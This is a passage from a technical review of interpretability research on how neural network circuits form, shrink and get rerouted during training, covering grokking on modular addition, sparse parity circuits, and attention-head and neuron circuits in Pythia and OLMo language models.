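1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a list of values, supplies the cosine and sine of both angles. At frequency 14, the cosines for 100 and 50 are −0.77 and 0.34, and the sines are 0.64 and 0.94.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these using the rule cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. This gives −0.77 × 0.34 − 0.64 × 0.94 = −0.86, the cosine for position 66. A similar rule gives the sine.
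3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum. This is 1 if they are at the same position and less than 1 otherwise.

The network then adds up the scores from all the circles, and the answer with the highest total wins. If every circle counts equally, the scores of three possible answers are:

| Frequency | Position of 100 | Position of 50 | Position of the sum | Score of 37 | Score of 38 | Score of 45 |
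|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44 | 22 | 66 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 110 | 55 | 52 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 32 | 16 | 48 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 19 | 66 | 85 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | | | | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

With frequency 14 alone, 45 would score almost as high as 37, so a small error could change the answer, but the other circles separate the two numbers.

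A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the trained network's logits. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the outputs of 433 neurons with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of one frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended this kind of analysis to other mathematical operations. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studied plain two-layer networks and found that they also use frequencies, in a process it calls majority voting.

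### Testing the same frequencies at every checkpoint

Nanda and colleagues then used the five frequencies to look back through training. At each checkpoint, they computed the network's logits for every pair of inputs and used a Fourier transform to split them into waves of different frequencies. They defined two measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after removing every wave except those at the key frequencies and a constant.
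- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the waves at the key frequencies.

Low restricted loss means the key frequencies are sufficient for the task, and high excluded loss means they are necessary to the network. The team used training pairs for excluded loss because a network that has only memorized does badly on other pairs, whichever frequencies are removed. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should have little effect on them.

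Both measures track the same five frequencies throughout training, much as a fixed-circuit trace tracks the same edges. But they ablate waves in the network's output rather than neurons or heads, so a frequency could move from one group of neurons to another without changing either measure. Like any trace based on the finished network, they would also miss an earlier solution that used other frequencies.

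Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases:

| Epochs | Phase | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorization | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the ordinary training and test losses were flat. Yet the network increasingly relied on the key frequencies, even for pairs it had already memorized, and its computation with those frequencies improved. The algorithm was therefore forming well before test performance jumped.

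A working algorithm may not improve the score, because the memorizing part of the network also affects the output. Suppose that, for an unseen pair, the generalizing part gives the right answer a lead of 4 over some wrong answer, while the memorizing part gives the wrong answer a lead of 6. The wrong answer then leads by 2. If weight decay halves the memorizing part's contribution, the right answer leads by 1, although the generalizing part has not changed.

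The real change was less clear-cut than this, because restricted loss kept falling during cleanup. Whether the algorithm was complete at epoch 9,400 depends on how low restricted loss must be to count as sufficient. The dates are a more reliable guide to the order of events than to when the algorithm was finished.

The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell faster during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both. With less weight decay the networks took longer to grok, and with no regularization they did not grok. The delay before generalization disappeared when the team gave the networks enough data.

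Restricted and excluded loss apply only to a network whose algorithm is already known. No single Fourier measure works even for all arithmetic tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the best indicator of grokking on addition was how few frequencies dominate certain weights. For multiplication, the balance between sines and cosines was the better indicator.

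### Parity: six or eight neurons out of 1,000

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for an actual subset of neurons. Their network received 40 values, each 1 or −1, and had to output the product of three of them, with no indication of which three. It had a single layer of 1,000 neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples with weight decay. It fitted the training examples early, stayed near chance on other inputs for a long time, and then suddenly got them right.

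At each point in training, the team ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removed them, starting with the smallest. They kept the fewest neurons that still gave the same prediction as the whole network on every input in a chosen set. This is a re-extraction trace, but the circuit has to match the network's predictions, whether or not they are right, so the trace gives a circuit size even while the network is memorizing. The method guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit, in which at least one neuron is needed.

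The circuit was large during memorization and shrank by orders of magnitude as accuracy on unseen inputs jumped. In five runs, it ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. The researchers could see the drop in size using only the training data, although training accuracy had stopped changing long before.

These sizes may reflect how the network computes parity. Three values can be combined in eight ways, so eight neurons are enough if each recognizes one combination. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a network with six, and they speculate that their trained networks use variants of these two designs. But four neurons are enough. If *X* is the sum of the three values, then:

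product = 1 + 2 × ReLU(*X* − 1) − ReLU(*X* + 1) − ReLU(−*X* − 1)

For three 1s, *X* is 3 and the formula gives 1 + 4 − 4 − 0 = 1. For two 1s and one −1, *X* is 1 and the formula gives 1 + 0 − 2 − 0 = −1. Training never found this solution, but the shortest-path network did reach its theoretical minimum. A circuit that has stopped shrinking may therefore still be larger than the task requires.

Merrill and colleagues traced the small circuit's neurons back through training to see where the circuit came from. Until shortly before the jump, these neurons had weights about as large on average as those of the other neurons. Their weights then grew rapidly while the others' slowly decayed. The weights of the neurons that had dominated during memorization grew slightly at first, then shrank away. The team describes this as competition between a dense subnetwork that generalizes poorly and a sparse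 one that generalizes well.

Growing weights can make a circuit smaller because the prediction depends only on the sign of the output. Suppose a few neurons contribute 2 and all the others together contribute −3. The output is −1, so a circuit needs some of the others to match its sign. If the weights of the few neurons grow until those neurons contribute 10, the output is positive with or without the rest. The measured circuit then shrinks to those few neurons, even though the others contribute as much as before.

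Merrill and colleagues also ran a fixed-circuit trace, testing how often the final neurons alone agreed with the full network on unseen inputs. Agreement became complete only around the jump. Before then, the full network was mostly guessing on those inputs, so a subnetwork that already computed parity would have disagreed with it about half the time. The trace therefore shows when the sparse neurons began to determine the network's output, but not whether they could compute parity earlier. Testing them against the correct answers would show whether they could, as restricted loss does for addition.

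A separate experiment on modular arithmetic suggests that the dense subnetwork also did more than store answers. Before grokking, a transformer trained on addition already scored above chance on unseen pairs. Its accuracy matched the share of those pairs it had seen in reverse order, such as 50 + 100 instead of 100 + 50. On division, where order matters, accuracy before grokking was near zero. Merrill and colleagues conclude that before the network learned to add, it had learned that order doesn't matter in addition.

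### Why weight decay can favour the general method

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why a network that already fits its training data would change its method. Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower its loss by making the correct answers' logits larger. This usually takes larger weights, but weight decay pushes the weights toward zero. Training therefore tends to strengthen what Varma and colleagues call efficient circuits, which produce large logits from small weights. They measure weight size by the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

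Grokking then needs three conditions: the network must contain both a memorizing and a generalizing circuit, the generalizing one must be more efficient, and it must be slower to learn. The team built a simple simulation in which two lookup tables competed under weight decay. With all three conditions, the test loss fell late. When they made the generalizing table less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay.

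The amount of training data decides which circuit is more efficient. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, while a circuit that can add handles new examples without changing. Suppose the adding circuit needs squared weights totalling 100 to produce logits of a given size, and the memorizing circuit needs 0.1 for each example. With 500 examples, the memorizing circuit needs only 50, so it is more efficient. With 3,000 examples it needs 300, so the adding circuit is more efficient. The two are equal at 1,000 examples, which would be the critical dataset size. Stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion, so it should not change that size.

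Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them mainly on addition modulo 113:

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More data makes memorizing less efficient but does not affect generalizing | Compared networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, with networks that relied almost entirely on the sine and cosine method | Confirmed, with large differences between random starts |
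| A network that has grokked will return to memorizing if its dataset becomes small enough | Trained on all pairs, then continued on a small subset | Below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell sharply to near zero |
| The accuracy left after this reversal does not depend on the strength of weight decay | Repeated the test with different strengths | The results almost coincided |
| Near the critical size, some networks will end with a mixture of both circuits | Ran 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs | At least six clearly settled at partial accuracy |

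The reversal, called ungrokking, is the most informative result because the researchers only removed training examples, so the network had nothing new to learn that could have overwritten its method. The evidence for mixed circuits is weaker because it comes from a few runs, and the theory allows such mixtures but doesn't require them.

The theory depends on weight decay, but Varma and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had observed grokking without it, although grokking was then slower and harder to produce. Miller and colleagues also note that neural networks can grok with no explicit regularization. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay but weaker, and they regard their explanation as part of the answer.

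Efficiency is also different from circuit size. Two parallel edges with weights of 0.5 can replace one edge with a weight of 1, and the sum of their squared weights is half as large. So a more efficient circuit may have more parts, and the argument doesn't by itself explain why a generalizing circuit would shrink.

### From weight norm to compressed size

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that weight norm is too crude a measure of a network's simplicity, because small weights can still store a lot of fine detail. They instead measured how far the network could be compressed. They rounded its weights and replaced its weight matrices with simpler approximations, as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount. They then ran an ordinary file-compression program on the result and recorded the file size.

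On modular addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the compressed size rose while the networks memorized and fell as they generalized. The same pattern appeared with larger and smaller allowed changes in the loss. Networks trained without regularization never generalized and their compressed size stayed high, so these experiments don't show what happens when a network groks without regularization. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) describes another complexity measure, the Linear Mapping Number, which reportedly follows grokking where weight norm does not.

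These results improve on the 2023 evidence in one respect, since computing a file size doesn't require knowing which algorithm the network learned. But the file covers the whole network, so it would shrink whether a memorizing circuit disappeared, the generalizing circuit lost unnecessary parts, or the same circuit's weights were stored less precisely.

### Heuristics that outlive their use

A network can also keep a method that no longer affects its ordinary answers. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A network could get every training example right by checking either whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or whether the brackets were properly nested. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of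 each bracket but are not properly nested.

Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay did neither. They accepted an unusual string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. This rule would get only about 75% of the ordinary examples right, but the networks scored at least 99% on those, so they must have used a better method there. All the one-layer networks trained with weight decay counted brackets on the unusual strings.

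Li and colleagues suggest that the first-bracket rule belongs to a vestigial circuit, one that the network needed early in training but not later. They propose that the network learned to suppress this circuit on ordinary inputs but not on unusual ones. In support, they found that one-layer networks that ended up counting had often gone through stages where their accuracy on unusual strings matched the first-bracket rule. Li and colleagues infer the circuit from the networks' answers and present it as a hypothesis, so the evidence is more tentative than He and colleagues imply when they cite it as showing that early heuristic circuits form and that regularization later removes them.

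Weight decay also leaves some harmful components in place. In networks with more layers, Li and colleagues found attention heads that made the nesting rule work less well on unusual strings. Forcing all the heads in these networks to spread their attention evenly improved accuracy. The harmful heads were more common in networks trained with weight decay.

### A rival circuit or surplus parts

There are two main accounts of what regularization removes. In one, it eventually removes a memorizing circuit that competes with a generalizing circuit. In the other, the network already generalizes, and training trims surplus parts from its solution. He and colleagues interpret their shortest-path results as trimming.

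A shrinking circuit may reflect the loss of a competing memorizing circuit or the trimming of the generalizing one, depending on the sufficiency test. If the smallest sufficient circuit has to match the network's own predictions, as in the parity experiment, it will include the memorizing circuit for as long as that circuit affects those predictions. If it has to give correct answers on unseen inputs, including the memorizing circuit would only make it worse, so it should leave that circuit out from the start. Shrinkage under this second test is therefore better evidence of trimming, provided the search is good enough to leave out useless parts.

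The test suggested for the extra edges in the shortest-path network is more direct: at the earlier checkpoint, ablate only the parts that later disappear. The researcher then measures how far the right answer leads the others, separately for different kinds of input:

| What the disappearing parts are | Training inputs | Unseen inputs of the same kind | Unusual inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memorizing rival | Lead falls | Lead rises | Hard to predict |
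| Surplus parts that still contribute to the solution | Lead falls | Lead falls | Lead falls wherever the solution works |
| A vestigial heuristic | Little change | Little change | Lead changes |
| Parts that do nothing | No change | No change | No change |

In the invented example of an unseen pair, removing the memorizing part would turn a deficit of 2 into a lead of 4. Unseen inputs are therefore needed to tell a rival from surplus parts.

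Existing records contain part of this test. For addition, restricted loss began to fall while the full network's test loss was still flat. The key frequencies were getting better at the task, but the rest of the output hid the improvement, which fits competition from a rival part of the network. For shortest paths, the full network worked while the final ten edges alone still failed, which fits trimming. The parity record is harder to classify because the fixed-circuit trace measured how well the sparse neurons matched the network's predictions, not the right answers.

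Even for addition, the circuit competing with the general solution may not be a separate store of answers throughout training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes the final stage of grokking as weight decay pruning unneeded frequencies from a Fourier solution that is already present but disturbed. Restricted loss can't distinguish this from the removal of a lookup table, since it filters out the other frequencies whatever produced them. Excluded loss gives a hint, because it rose throughout circuit formation, so the other frequencies were getting worse at reproducing even the training answers. By cleanup, what remained of the memorizing circuit may have been closer to noise than to a working alternative.

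Based on the argument from efficiency, researchers could also train the same network on datasets of different sizes and compare the weights of the parts that later disappear. If those parts memorize examples, they should need larger weights when there are more examples to store, whereas surplus parts of a general solution should not.

Both checks are harder when the two methods share neurons, because ablating a shared neuron damages both methods. Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem by separating frequencies in the output, which they could do only because they had already worked out how the network adds.

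## Language models: circuits that change after the skill is learned

The networks that learned shortest paths, addition and parity were each trained on one task or a few related ones. A language model learns grammar, facts and much else with the same weights, and no theorem gives the size of the smallest circuit for any of these skills. Researchers can still follow such circuits through training, because some organisations publish their models' weights from many points during training. The models learn simple grammar very early, so researchers can study what happens to a circuit afterwards over almost the whole training run.

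### Heads come and go while the method stays

Tigges and colleagues carried out the first broad study of this kind. Earlier researchers had mostly followed circuits in toy networks, or in language models that fill in blanks instead of continuing a text. Tigges and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, each trained on 300 billion tokens. They chose four simple tasks: indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, completing a date range with a later year, and choosing the pronoun that fits a name. For each model, task and checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks that met their 80% threshold.

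Models of different sizes learned each task after training on similar amounts of text, and the types of head the task requires also appeared at similar points in training. Performance then stayed fairly stable, but individual heads kept gaining and losing roles.

In indirect object identification, a name-mover head copies the right name to the end of the sentence. One test for this behaviour passes names directly through a head's weights and measures how often the name comes out among the five highest-scoring tokens. By this test, head 6 in layer 4 of Pythia-160m started to copy names after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. At about 2 million tokens per step, that is roughly step 2,000 to step 14,000 out of 143,000. Similarly, the model's main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a series, such as "May" after "April", lost this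 behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer showed more of it.

The role tests pick the heads anew at each checkpoint. In every model tested, once the circuit had formed, the share of each step's effect that came from heads of the expected type stayed level. These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in which heads copy the right name or suppress words that have already appeared. The shares did not change much when the heads changed. A fixed-circuit trace that followed the name-mover head would therefore give the false impression that the model had lost part of its method at 30 billion tokens.

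These tests covered only indirect object identification, so they don't show whether the method was equally stable on the other three tasks. A share of 50% also means that half of the effect came from heads the team could not classify, and some of those may have been using another method all along. It is also unclear how a model keeps its score when a head drops out. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair, in which other parts make up for the loss, is a plausible explanation, but they leave the question open.

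The larger models kept more stable sets of heads and blocks than the smaller ones, and in general the circuits slowly came to resemble the final one. The number of nodes followed no clear pattern over time, staying about the same in some cases and rising and falling considerably in others. Average circuit size correlated with model size, with coefficients of 0.9 for date ranges, 0.72 for both indirect objects and agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. In larger models, more heads seem to share the same role. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, still reports that circuit size correlates with model size and can fluctuate considerably while the algorithm remains the same.

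### From hundreds of neurons to a few dozen

Yao and colleagues studied one of those tasks, subject–verb agreement, but counted neurons instead of heads and blocks. They used Pythia-1b and ten training runs of Pythia-410m, each with a different random seed. A typical test sentence begins "The guard near the doctors", and the model has to give "is" a higher probability than "are". The task is difficult partly because the second noun can differ in number from the subject, so a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will often be wrong.

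Up to step 512, every model preferred the singular verb whatever the subject was. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the models had learned subject-verb agreement. The median accuracy of the Pythia-410m runs then fell from 97% to about 92% by the end of training. Pythia-1b fell from 99% to 95% over the same period, and its errors at the end were all on sentences where one noun was singular and the other plural.

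To count the neurons involved at each checkpoint, the team worked as follows:

1. They gave every MLP neuron a score at the subject's position. The score is the neuron's activity multiplied by the slope of the agreement gap, which is how much the model's preference for the right verb would change if that activity rose slightly. They computed the slopes with relevance patching, a method that replaces each non-linear step with a straight line to make the slopes less noisy.
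2. They ranked the neurons from the highest score to the lowest.
3. They looked for the shortest list from the top of the ranking that met their 50% thresholds for necessity and swap sufficiency.

The counts for seven of the ten runs and for Pythia-1b were:

| Training run | Step 2,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m, seed 0 | 766 | 152 | 55 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
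| Pythia-410m, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Pythia-410m, seed 5 | 477 | 319 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| Pythia-410m, seed 2 | 345 | 153 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| Pythia-410m, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| Pythia-410m, seed 3 (loss spike) | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Pythia-410m, seed 4 (loss spike) | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |
| Pythia-1b | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |

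The other three runs started with 467 to 569 neurons and ended with 8 to 14. Across all ten runs of Pythia-410m, the median fell from about 470 neurons at step 2,000 to 51 at step 8,000 and about 20 at step 18,000. It then hardly changed, ending at about 22. Most of the shrinkage therefore happened after the models had learned the skill, but still within the first eighth of training.

The relative threshold is unlikely to explain this fall. The median agreement gap was 3.35 at step 2,000 and 3.39 at the end, so a threshold of half the gap was almost the same at both points.

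The ranking is a more serious concern, because if the scores were less accurate early in training, the team would have needed more neurons to reach 50%, and the early circuits would look larger than they were. To check this in Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues scored the neurons again with a method that also counts a neuron's effect through later MLP blocks. They measured how much of the effect of 1,024 neurons came from the top 16. With the original scores, these 16 supplied 12% of the necessity and 18% of the swap sufficiency at step 2,000, compared with 52% and 65% at the end. The second set of scores gave nearly the same figures. But both sets rely on the same straight-line approximation, so they could share an error. A comparison with integrated gradients, which doesn't use that approximation, covered only the final checkpoint. Removing neurons one at a time from the 555 at step 2,000 would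 show more directly how many of them the circuit needed.

Several circuits grew again later. Between steps 50,000 and 143,000, the circuit for seed 2 grew from 23 neurons to 48, and all 23 earlier neurons remained. The circuits for seed 9 and Pythia-1b also grew, with nearly all their old neurons still present. Some of this growth may come from the rough estimates between powers of two. But a fall of the same size would count as shrinkage, so a doubling is hard to dismiss.

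The runs with seeds 3 and 4 are different because each had a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss, at about step 83,000 for seed 3 and step 123,000 for seed 4. The neuron counts rose sharply at the same points. In the run with seed 3, agreement did not suffer, and the circuit later shrank again to 30 neurons. This run kept none of its earlier neurons, so a test of only the model's grammar would have missed that the circuit at this position had been completely replaced. In the run with seed 4, the model lost much of its ability, relearned it, and ended training with 255 neurons.

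Yao and colleagues interpret these two runs as signs of a general pressure towards fewer neurons after the skill is learned. The run with seed 3 fits this interpretation well because its circuit shrank twice. The run with seed 4 fits only if its circuit would have shrunk again with more training.

### A new route for the same signal

The neurons at the subject's position can register whether the subject is singular or plural, but the model chooses the verb several words later. Attention heads carry the information across. In Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers of eight heads each, three heads did most of this work. Their names give the layer and the head, both counted from zero, so L15 H7 is in the last layer. The table shows the lower of each head's necessity and swap sufficiency:

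| Step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5% | 48.4% | Under 2% |
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Head L13 H7 contributed almost nothing when the model first learned agreement and became the main contributor sometime between steps 8,000 and 18,000. A fixed-circuit trace based on this head would therefore date the skill many thousands of steps too late. The shift was gradual, and the model used both routes for a long time, which may be why accuracy did not collapse in between.

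Yao and colleagues also tested which heads carried each neuron's effect on the verb. They swapped a neuron's activity for its value on the partner sentence and measured the effect, then repeated the swap while preventing one head from picking up the change. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have travelled through that head. Early in training, the top neurons worked mainly through L15 H7. Later, many worked through both L15 H7 and L13 H7, and by the end most worked through L13 H7.

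The neurons changed much less than the route. Of the 21 neurons in the circuit at the subject's position at step 18,000, 18 were still in it at the end of training. This is possible because each part of a transformer adds its output to a running total that all later layers can read. A new head can start to read the number of the subject from that total without any change in the neurons that put it there.

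The routes shifted in Pythia-410m too. The leading head at step 2,000 had lost its lead by the end in six of the ten runs, and the top three heads changed in all ten. In those six runs, the new leader was in an earlier layer three times, a later layer twice, and the same layer once.

Pythia-1b came to depend more on a single head, but most runs of Pythia-410m came to depend less on one. The leading head's score was lower at the end than at step 2,000 in eight of the ten runs, and the median fell from 69% to 54%. In those runs, the circuit became more compact at one stage but not at another, since it used fewer neurons at the subject's position but relied less on a single head to carry the signal.

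### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the final checkpoint of Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues put together a circuit that runs from the subject to the verb. It has three stages:

- **Detecting the number.** Ten neurons at the subject's position, in layers 1 to 12, respond to plural nouns. One of them, in layer 5, has an average activity of 3.31 on plural nouns, but about −0.1 on singular nouns and on words that aren't nouns. The circuit therefore treats the singular as the default.
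- **Carrying it.** L13 H7 moves this information to the position just before the verb.
- **Choosing the verb.** Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 act on the result. One raises "are", "were" and "have" after a plural subject, and another raises "is", "was" and "has" after a singular one. Five of the eight push against the right verb. Setting those five to their averages increases the agreement gap by about 25%.

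The full model's agreement gap was 3.48. Setting every neuron in the circuit to its average value reduced the gap to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Giving the neurons their values from the partner sentence instead moved the gap to −2.29, a swap sufficiency of 83%. The region these neurons came from has more than 6,000 times as many, but applying the same interventions to all of it gave only slightly higher necessity (83%) and swap sufficiency (88%).

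Most of this effect comes from the head, L13 H7, which on its own is 67% necessary and has a swap sufficiency of 68%. The 18 neurons add 11 and 15 percentage points, respectively. The head alone would meet the standard used for the neuron counts, which is at least 50% on both measures. The neurons are included because the head alone cannot explain how the model detects the number and uses it.

The signal can be narrowed further, to a single direction in the head's output. That output is a list of 256 numbers at each position, and the team trained a search program to find the direction that matters most for agreement. Changing only that direction had an effect of about 71% on both measures, slightly more than changing the whole output. Changing everything else in the output had almost no effect.

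The researchers built this circuit partly by hand. They used a single head, although L15 H2 and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. They left out the first MLP block, which may be where the model first computes number, because disabling it damaged the model's predictions in general. They started with 21 neurons, most chosen by score and a few because another method had identified them, and then removed the three that mattered least. They acknowledge that a smaller or better circuit may exist. The circuit is a sparse description of one route, but it is not minimal in any of the senses set out earlier.

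They also ran a partial version of the usual sufficiency test, replacing the values of all the other MLP neurons in the region with values from randomly chosen sentences. The gap stayed at about 3.5, even when the subject of the other sentence had the opposite number, so those neurons contribute little to the choice. But the other heads and the neurons at the preposition still worked normally, so the test doesn't show that 18 neurons and one head could choose the verb alone.

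The circuit also worked well on sentences the team had not used to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, necessity was 73% and swap sufficiency was 82%. The figures were similar for nouns and verbs outside the original lists, and for subjects followed by a relative clause. But putting an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", cut swap sufficiency to 42%. The neurons that determine the verb may work only directly after a noun phrase. If so, the model must have other parts for other sentences, and a circuit for agreement in general would be larger than this one.

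### Why one record shrinks and the other fluctuates

Both teams studied agreement in Pythia models, but one found circuits that shrink and the other found no clear pattern. Much of the difference is probably because they counted different things.

Pythia-1b has only 16 MLP blocks, so when its circuit shrank from 555 neurons to 31, the number of blocks containing those neurons could have fallen from at most 16. The ten neurons that detect plurals in the hand-built circuit are spread over seven blocks, so a count of blocks would still give seven. The method of Tigges and colleagues could therefore miss nearly all of the shrinkage. Both teams treated heads as single units, and neither study shows a general trend towards fewer of them.

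The neuron counts also cover only the subject's position, whereas Tigges and colleagues searched the whole graph. Other positions became more important during training. The highest neuron score at the preposition rose from about 3% of the highest score at the subject at step 2,000 to 59% by the end. L13 H7 also began to read from the preposition, and eventually took about half as much from there as from the subject. A search of the whole graph would include these additions, which a count at the subject would miss. If neurons later in the sentence amplify a weak signal, fewer neurons at the subject would be enough to determine the verb, so the count there could even fall.

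The full group of 1,024 neurons seems to include neurons from all the important positions, so comparing it with the top 16 suggests that the effect becomes concentrated in fewer neurons at other positions too, not just at the subject. But the comparison covers only two checkpoints of one model, so it cannot show whether the size of the whole circuit falls steadily, or falls and then rises.

Circuit size also depends on the threshold. A circuit that has to keep 80% of the full model's score needs many parts that each contribute a little, and small changes in the ranking can add or remove several of them. A circuit that has to keep only 50% consists mostly of the strongest parts. When Yao and colleagues raised their threshold to 70%, the counts still tended to fall, but the count for Pythia-1b rose again at the last checkpoint. They think this is because the final circuit relies more on neurons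 just before the verb, which the count leaves out.

Finally, the neuron counts come from six widely spaced checkpoints, so they miss any ups and downs in between. Even so, the count rose by half or more at some point in five of the eleven training runs. The counts are therefore better described as falling steeply early on and then fluctuating moderately. Some of the fluctuation in the larger study may also come from the search, since Méloux and colleagues found that repeated searches of a single model select different edges.

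Both studies found in several models that heads can be replaced after a model has learned a task, so this claim is well established. There is strong evidence that circuits come to use fewer neurons at the subject's position in one grammatical task, but little evidence that whole circuits shrink. To settle whether they do, someone could count neurons at every position, use the ordinary sufficiency test, and apply both thresholds to the same checkpoints.

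### Circuits for facts

A model learns the rule for agreement once but keeps learning facts throughout training, so its circuit for recalling facts may grow. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) studies this by training already trained models further on new material. It tracks "knowledge circuits", which should reproduce the whole model's performance on a set of facts on their own, a requirement close to the usual sufficiency test. *Emergence and localisation of semantic role circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) studies circuits for semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom. Yao and colleagues list it with other recent work on how circuits emerge.

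In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined OLMo-7B at 40 checkpoints, from 20 billion to 838 billion training tokens, and again at the end of training, after about 2.7 trillion. They tested it on 160 facts of ten types, with prompts such as "Canada has the capital city of". The model reached 80% accuracy on facts about places after about 100 billion tokens, and on facts about people, such as the author of a book, after about 290 billion. The team suggest that people's names are harder because the training text contains many more well-known people than well-known places.

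To find the parts involved, the researchers traced the computation backwards from each output token, keeping only connections whose estimated contribution exceeded a threshold. They then sorted the model's 1,024 attention heads by how widely each appeared in these traces. General heads contribute across the whole sentence, while more specialised heads contribute mainly to the answers for one type of fact or for a single fact.

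| Heads in use | First checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specific to one type of fact | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to single facts | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, including a few others | 113 (11%) | 423 (41%) |

The specialised heads changed often. From one checkpoint to the next, a general head stayed general 95% of the time, but a head specific to single facts kept that role only 48% of the time and dropped out of use 29%. Hakimi and colleagues also report that the heads specific to single facts at the last intermediate checkpoint had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.2 with those in the final model. More than two-thirds of training took place between those two points, which makes the low similarity less surprising.

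The MLP blocks looked much more stable. All 32 were active throughout, and most had a general role. The team warn that this may partly be because each block contains thousands of neurons, so it is likely to be useful for something in every sentence. They also used a much higher threshold for blocks than for heads. A block that looks unchanged could still contain the kind of turnover that Yao and colleagues found among neurons.

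The rise from 113 heads to 423 doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that circuits become more compact, because these heads don't form a minimal sufficient circuit. The team never disabled the other heads to see whether the model could still recall the facts, because doing so at 40 checkpoints of a model this large would have taken too much computing time. A head that makes a large contribution is counted even if other heads could replace that contribution.

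The total also combines the heads for all 160 facts. Suppose that early in training five facts depend on the same 10 heads, and later each fact has four heads of its own. The total would rise from 10 heads to 20, even though the circuit for each fact had shrunk from 10 heads to four. To find out whether this happened in OLMo-7B, researchers would have to search for a sufficient circuit for each fact separately, at a few checkpoints after the model had learned it.

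## Finding out why a circuit shrinks

A circuit can appear to shrink for at least four reasons. Regularization may remove weights that the task doesn't need. A feature that several neurons shared may move onto one. The network may replace its method with one that uses fewer parts. Or the circuit may stay the same while the test gets easier, because the network has become more confident or the search's scores have become more accurate. Circuit sizes alone can't show which of these happened, so researchers have to change the training, the network or the test and see whether the size still falls.

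### An intervention for each explanation

If regularization is the cause, the circuit should shrink faster under a stronger penalty and stop shrinking without one. Researchers can test this by copying the network after it has learned the task but before the circuit shrinks, then training the copies with different penalties. Copies made earlier might never learn the task without regularization. For the shortest-path network, this would mean switching off the L1 penalty at epoch 1,000, when the circuit had 73 edges, and checking whether the circuit still shrinks to ten edges.

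Moving a feature onto one neuron can shrink a circuit without removing any information. Suppose one neuron holds 0.71*x* + 0.71*y* and another holds 0.71*x* − 0.71*y*. Adding the two and multiplying by 0.71 gives *x*, so a circuit for *x* needs both neurons. If training changes the weights so that one neuron holds *x* and the other holds *y*, the circuit for *x* needs only one. The squared weights into the two neurons add up to about 2 in both arrangements, so weight decay penalises both equally. The absolute weights add up to about 2.8 when the features are mixed and 2 when they are separate, so an L1 penalty favours separating them. Researchers can detect this kind of change by ablating directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Here, one direction carries *x* both before and after the change. If the circuit needs fewer neurons but the same number of directions, the feature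 has only changed its position.

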